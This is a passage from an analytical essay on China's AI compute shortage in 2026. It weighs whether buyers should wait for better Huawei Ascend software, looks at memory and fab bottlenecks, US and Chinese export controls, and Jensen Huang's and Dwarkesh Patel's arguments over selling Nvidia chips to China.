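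Ren is right that demand doesn't follow a straight line, but his conclusion that a surplus is "inevitable" doesn't follow. Demand can also rise faster than expected, as it did in 2026 when people began to use AI agents. Ten months after Ren's forecast, Xu said that Huawei couldn't meet demand in China. But Ren gave no date, so a surplus could still come, for example when the plants now under construction open.

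Liang also told investors that with current technology, demand from business customers would grow quickly but would eventually limit DeepSeek's revenue more than compute would. A possible surplus is a reason for buyers to sign up customers before ordering chips, but it has little bearing on whether they should wait for better software.

### A two-year example

An example shows when waiting for the software is worthwhile. A company can afford 100,000 chips and wants as much useful compute as possible over two years. A year later, chips that are twice as fast arrive at the same price. Huawei plans a similar pace. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives a roadmap in which peak 8-bit speed doubles from the Ascend 950DT to the 960 and again to the 970, with about a year between chips.

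The company can buy all 100,000 chips now. Immature software limits MFU to 15% in the first year, but experience raises it to 30% in the second, similar to what teams have measured on Ascend before and after tuning. Alternatively, the company can buy 16,000 chips now, learn on them, and spend the rest of the money on 84,000 of the faster chips a year later. One unit is the work one of today's chips would do in a year at full theoretical speed.

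| Plan | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 100,000 now | 100,000 × 15% = 15,000 | 100,000 × 30% = 30,000 | 45,000 |
| Buy 16,000 now and 84,000 later, reaching 30% MFU | 16,000 × 15% = 2,400 | 184,000 × 30% = 55,200 | 57,600 |
| Buy 16,000 now and 84,000 later, reaching 20% MFU | 16,000 × 15% = 2,400 | 184,000 × 20% = 36,800 | 39,200 |

The 184,000 counts each new chip as two of the old ones (16,000 + 2 × 84,000). Waiting gives the company 28% more compute if the small fleet teaches its engineers as much as the large one would have. If they learn only enough to reach 20%, it gives 13% less. The two plans are equal when MFU in the second year is

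(45,000 − 2,400) ÷ 184,000 ≈ 23%

So the small fleet has to deliver more than half of the improvement in MFU from 15% to 30%. Other assumptions matter as much. Each row of the next table changes one of them and holds the others fixed, with MFU back at 30%.

| Assumption | In the example | Where the gain from waiting disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the new chips, compared with the old | 2 times | 1.5 times |
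| Price of the new chips | The same | One third higher |
| Delivery of the new chips | Start of the second year | Three months late |
| Value of compute this year, compared with next year | The same | 2 times |

The price and delivery limits would be easy to exceed. Huawei and other Chinese designers raised chip prices by 20 to 50% in 2026, and a chip twice as fast normally costs more. Xu forecast the 950DT for the end of 2026 or early 2027, a range that already allows for most of a three-month delay.

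### When it pays to wait

Waiting makes the most sense when chips improve quickly and soon wear out or become obsolete. Liang told investors that a company could depreciate Nvidia's chips over five years but Huawei's over three at most, because after about two years an Ascend 950 would use too much electricity for the work it did. A chip that runs at half its later MFU for its first year loses a sixth of its lifetime output if it lasts three years, but only a tenth if it lasts five. Poor early software therefore wastes a larger share of an Ascend's lifetime output than of an Nvidia chip's.

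The new chips also have to speed up users' actual work. In the roadmap Forrester describes, the 960 has twice the 950DT's arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, but its links to other chips are only 10% faster. Suppose a training step on the 950DT spends half its time calculating and half exchanging data, about the split the Shenzhen team first measured on the older 910C. If the software can't overlap the two, the 960 finishes the step only about 1.4 times as fast, less than the 1.5 times needed to make waiting worthwhile. Engineers can recover some of the loss by sending less data or sending it during calculation, but they would have to do that work on the new chip.

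Waiting also costs more when a company has customers for its compute now. Liang said DeepSeek sets its prices so that new equipment pays for itself in about ten months. At that rate, a company that waits a year for a chip loses more income than the chip costs. Even a chip running at half its later efficiency would earn back 60% of its price in the first year. A company buying chips for a large training run may lose less by waiting, because it could train the same model faster on next year's chips.

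Waiting is less useful for a whole country than for a single buyer. Early buyers find the faults and write the kernels that let later buyers start at 30% MFU. If every company waited, MFU would stay at 15%. Suppliers would also get fewer orders and build fewer plants, which would prolong the shortage. A buyer can avoid some of this by taking a small fleet now and contracting for the next generation, so that suppliers can plan for its demand.

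The trade is worse for Huawei as a whole because a 960DT needs twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a 950DT, so the memory for 84,000 950DTs would be enough for only 42,000 960DTs. In the example, the second plan would then deliver 2,400 + 100,000 × 30% = 32,400 units, even at 30% MFU. A single rich buyer can avoid this by outbidding others for the new chips, but China can't.

### What a small cluster can prove

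Whether engineers can learn enough on a small cluster depends on the problem. They can tune a kernel on a few chips, and the Shenzhen team needed only 1,000 to find most of what was slowing V4-Pro. But on 16,000 chips, a fault that occurs once per million chip-hours would appear about every two and a half days, often enough for engineers to trace it.

Problems with recovery and networking, by contrast, grow with the cluster. Assume again that each chip fails once in five years, and that the software takes 15 minutes to find the bad chip, restart the job and repeat the lost work. The table shows how much of the time a single job would make progress.

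| Chips in the job | Time between failures | Share of time running |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 hours | 99% |
| 16,000 | 2.7 hours | 92% |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes | 64% |
| 256,000 | 10 minutes | 41% |

A team that had tested only 16,000 chips might reasonably decide that recovering in 15 minutes was good enough. With the same software, a cluster of 256,000 chips, the size Huawei is deploying, would lose more than half its time. The software would have to recover in about a minute to keep the cluster running 90% of the time.

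Large networks can't be fully tested at small scale either. Huawei plans up to 8,192 chips in each Atlas 950 SuperPoD, so 16,000 chips would nearly fill two. That is enough to test traffic inside a SuperPoD and between a pair of them. But the 256,000-card cluster would need more than 30 SuperPoDs, with many more routes where data could get stuck.

Building up in stages makes sense because a test at each size costs far less than a failed run at the next. Training on Chinese chips has grown roughly this way, from 8,192 chips in Huawei's largest run of 2025 to the 50,000 that Meituan reported in 2026. A developer that stops testing at a few thousand chips learns little about whether much larger runs will work.

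Testing in stages needn't delay production, because engineers can test one batch of chips while the factory makes the next. Huawei is doing much the same by testing 950DT supernodes before large-scale supply begins. A test could reveal a flaw in the chip after the factory has made many more, but most of the problems teams have reported on Ascend were in software, which Huawei can fix after delivery.

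### Memory and packaging before processor lines

The case for securing memory first is stronger, at least for this year's production. Patel and colleagues named HBM as Huawei's bottleneck in September 2025, and Epoch AI agrees. Huawei probably has enough dies for its 2026 Ascends, so money spent this year on HBM and the equipment to stack it would produce more accelerators than the same money spent on dies.

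But a company deciding what to build has to look several years ahead. Suppose a country can make enough memory for 60 accelerators a month and enough dies for 100, and that its monthly memory supply grows by enough for another 45 accelerators each year. Memory supply will overtake die supply in a little under a year. If a new fab takes three years to build and the planners wait until then to start one, the die supply will limit output to 100 accelerators a month until almost the end of the fourth year. If they start now, the fab will open after three years, and the die shortage will be almost a year shorter.

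China will face that second shortage if SMIC is right that computing chips will stay scarce after memory catches up in 2028. A fab started at the end of 2026 might open in 2029, so waiting for memory to become plentiful would mean starting several years too late. The sensible approach is to prioritize spending on memory for current production while also starting the fabs, even though some of their early output may have no memory to go with it.

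Storing surplus dies is a poor solution because, on Huawei's roadmap, a die that waits two years for memory would compete with chips four times as fast. Huawei can put some of the surplus dies into the Ascend 950PR, which appears not to need HBM. That gives it more chips for inference, though not for the large training runs DeepSeek wants to do.

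## Export controls and China's dependence on Nvidia software

China could ease its compute shortage by importing Nvidia chips, but the American government restricts the trade to limit China's computing power, and the Chinese government restricts it because it wants Chinese companies to buy from Chinese designers. The American disagreement over selling chips to China is largely about whether China's bigger problem is a lack of good software for its own chips or a lack of factories to make enough of them.

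### What Washington restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, first restricted AI chips in October 2022 and revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). American and allied governments have separate rules for chips, memory and machines. In early December 2026 they stood as follows:

| What China wants | Current rule | What Congress may add |
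|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips | The United States bans their sale to China | A ban in law for at least 18 months (AI Overwatch Act) |
| Nvidia's H200, one generation older | The bureau reviews each application | Location tracking for advanced chips sent abroad (Chip Security Act) |
| Remote use of chips in other countries | Large clusters need a licence | Further limits (AI Overwatch Act) |
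| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | The United States has banned sales since the end of 2024 | |
| Lithography machines | The Netherlands bars ASML from selling its extreme-ultraviolet machines and its best deep-ultraviolet ones | Limits on most of the remaining deep-ultraviolet machines (MATCH Act) |

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills will probably become law.

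The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made H200 sales to China possible in January 2026. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent tester in the United States must check the chips. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad. A rule of 16 November requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that would give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. At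 an MFU of 30%, that many chips would need about 17 months to pretrain a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The limit therefore rules out large training runs but allows small clusters that serve users.

Tencent president Martin Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. In *The Lithography Lever*, a podcast discussion published by Jordan Schneider, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could reach almost a million H100-equivalents in Southeast Asia. China had about another million in chips of its own design, and the United States had more than 30 million.

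### What Beijing discourages

In December 2025, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted. The officials considered allowing imports only for companies that also bought Chinese accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. By July 2026, Beijing was directly pressing AI companies to use more domestic chips, according to market sources cited in Jay Liu's *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (2026).

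The shortage has at times pushed Chinese officials towards allowing purchases of Nvidia chips. In September they signalled that some companies could buy a new Nvidia chip designed for professional computers, according to Qianer Liu in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*.

Several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November. Around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason.

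The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would provide about two thirds of the peak computing power of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. They also contain about 86 million gigabytes of HBM, almost twice what Huawei's stockpile held at the start of the year. Selling finished chips gives China some of the benefit of the memory that the US government won't let it buy separately.

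Chinese companies would evidently buy more Nvidia chips if they could. A rack of B300s, which the United States bans from China, costs about $2.8 million there and $600,000 elsewhere, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Part of the Chinese price pays smugglers for their risk.

### Huang's case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the fullest case for selling Nvidia chips to China in an April 2026 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Jensen Huang*. He said that developers are the most important part of Nvidia's ecosystem and that half of the world's AI developers are in China. He argued that these developers now write for CUDA first, but that if they can't buy Nvidia chips, they will write for Huawei's and improve them the way CUDA's users improved Nvidia's.

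Chinese companies release many of the leading open models, which anyone can download. Huang argued that if their engineers tune those models for Huawei's chips, customers in India, the Middle East and Africa will buy Chinese hardware because the models run best on it. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first. He compared the danger to what happened to the American telecommunications industry, which he said American policy had driven out of most of the world.

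Huang also denied that controls keep compute from China. He said China can make up for slower chips by linking more of them, because it has plenty of processor dies and older memory, cheap electricity, and empty data centres with power. He believed China already had an abundance of the chips needed to train Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. He wanted American companies to get the best chips first but thought Nvidia should still compete in China.

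The US government had made a similar argument in January. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Huang has an obvious interest in selling more chips, as the blogger thezvi stresses in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. His position has also weakened since April. In November he resigned for 11 days after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of a company that the authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 3 December he told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). That admission weakens his assurances about where the chips go, but not his argument about developers.

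### The reply

Dwarkesh Patel said he was undecided about chip sales and was deliberately arguing against his guest. His main point was that extra compute helps at any level. A Chinese developer with more chips can train a better model and run more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. He also argued that because Anthropic reached Mythos's abilities first, it could give American companies time to fix their software before others caught up.

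He also doubted that sales would tie Chinese developers to Nvidia. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies built competing cars and phones anyway. American labs already run their models on several kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Huang answered that computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands, and that moving a model to another chip takes a lot of work.

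Porting software between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is getting easier, since coding agents and languages such as TileLang now do part of the work. This weakens both halves of Huang's argument, because Chinese engineers can leave CUDA more easily even if Nvidia keeps selling to them, and customers elsewhere can more easily move a Chinese model from Huawei's chips to Nvidia's.

Patel then pointed to a tension in Huang's position. If Nvidia's chips are much better than Huawei's, selling them gives China more compute. If China can do just as well without Nvidia's chips, it is hard to see why its developers would stay on CUDA once they could buy them. Huang replied that people settle for the only option they have when there is no better one. That explains why Chinese developers would switch back to Nvidia, but it also implies that controls leave them with worse chips.

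### What each side assumes about the bottleneck

Huang's argument holds only if software, rather than chip production, is the binding constraint on China. If China can make as many Ascends as it wants but ordinary teams can't use them well, each Nvidia chip sold there takes the place of an Ascend that someone would have bought, and Huawei loses a user who would have found its bugs. Sales would then delay China's ecosystem and do little harm to the United States, because China could have made the compute itself.

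Patel's argument depends on production being the constraint. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, an imported H200 adds to the total supply instead of replacing an Ascend. Nvidia sales could still slow the development of Huawei's software if the best engineers worked on Nvidia chips and left the Ascends to less demanding users. This is the stronger version of Huang's case, since Huawei had that problem after 2019, when it kept its few chips for state industries and public services.

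A rough calculation shows how long such a delay would have to last. Assume that all the chips can reach an MFU of 30% and that the H200s last five years. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would then do

600,000 × 30% × 5 = 900,000 units of work

where a unit is what one H100 would do in a year at full theoretical speed. Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 comes to about 1.44 million H100-equivalents. If the H200s held those Ascends at an MFU of 15% for an extra year, China would lose 1.44 million × 15%, or about 216,000 units. The delay would therefore have to last more than four years before the sale left China with less compute. If Huawei's fleet were three times as large, about 17 months would be enough.

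So the case for selling is weakest now, while Huawei has relatively few chips for better software to improve, and it gets stronger as Huawei's output grows. The calculation covers only China's compute, but Huang also cares about who sells chips to the rest of the world.

### What happened after April

DeepSeek released V4 nine days after Patel published the interview, and it ran on Huawei's Ascend chips the same day. This was close to what Huang had feared. Orders for the chips rose sharply, which shows that one well-supported model can shift demand. But V4 didn't lock anyone out of American hardware, since it also ran on Nvidia's chips and DeepSeek published the CUDA version of its new routine.

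Chip supply couldn't rise quickly to meet the extra orders, and Huawei was still short of chips in September. Chinese chips can spread across the world, as Huang fears, only if Huawei has chips to export, and for now it doesn't.

DeepSeek's purchases are also better explained by a shortage of chips than by a shortage of software. Its founder said it was buying both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascends in the spring of 2026 and wanted far more Nvidia chips. DeepSeek wrote software for Huawei's chips even though it had access to Nvidia's, but that access very probably let it put off the harder work of pretraining on Huawei's.

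Other Chinese developers seem to have kept using Nvidia's chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Four years of controls evidently hadn't driven these developers off CUDA, but the controls hadn't kept the chips out either.

Huawei has probably overtaken Nvidia in legal sales in China. It expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, or $3 billion a quarter on average, while Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips there in the quarter to 25 October. Those sales were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, and Nvidia now expects none. Huang cited Huawei's record year as proof that China doesn't need Nvidia, but two governments were holding Nvidia back, so Huawei's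 lead is weak evidence of which company's chips developers would choose.

Huang's claim that China has plenty of chips is his weakest. He said Huawei had shipped "millions", but Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million for 2026, which together would have about half the computing power that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. The empty data centres he mentioned can't make up the difference, because China doesn't have enough advanced chips to fill them.

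American rules have also kept changing, moving from the H100 to the H800, the H20 and the H200, and Trump suggested in November that Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). A Chinese company that can't predict which chips it will be able to buy next year has good reason to prepare its software for Ascend even when Nvidia is selling. Huawei's Eric Xu gave much the same reason in 2025 for not building on CUDA.

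### Chips, memory and machines

If production is the bottleneck, controls on memory and chipmaking machines hurt China more in the long run than controls on finished chips, because they restrict Huawei's production of Ascend chips. They are also harder to work around. Software for Ascend improved a great deal within a year, but CXMT was still preparing limited production of advanced HBM almost two years after the American ban. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and SMIC still has none.

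Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) say that about 40% of the chips on a wafer work when made with the older deep-ultraviolet machines that SMIC uses instead, compared with the usual 80%. The defect rate of Huawei's phone processors implies a similar figure, 35%, for an Ascend 950 die.

China can still buy many of these machines. It imported roughly 90 immersion systems, the more capable kind of deep-ultraviolet machine, in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Schneider's introduction to the podcast. At that rate it could approach or even match American AI chipmaking within a decade. Nick Brown, whose paper the podcast discusses, wants to cut off these imports, and the MATCH Act would do much of that. The act would give allied governments eight months to adopt similar rules. It would also require toolmakers to get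 American permission to service restricted machines already in China, which earlier drafts would have banned outright.

Hindustan Times objects that the act would hurt industries far beyond AI. Chinese plants use the same machines to make about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Makers of older memory use them too, and the industry is counting on new Chinese supply to lower prices. ASML also earned 19% of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026, and that revenue helps fund the research that keeps it ahead.

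The newspaper also expects a ban to speed up China's development of its own chipmaking tools. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking-tool sales has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter. Huang makes the same argument about software, and a ban probably would have that effect. But Chinese toolmakers have to match decades of work in optics and precision engineering, and open-source projects and coding agents can't help them much with that.

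A ban on new chipmaking machines would have little effect on Huawei's output in 2027, because Chinese plants already have, by one estimate, at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The effect would come later, when SMIC needs new lines for processor dies and CXMT needs them for memory. Denying H200s to Chinese buyers reduces China's compute as soon as a buyer goes without them. In late 2026, much of that restriction came from Beijing itself.
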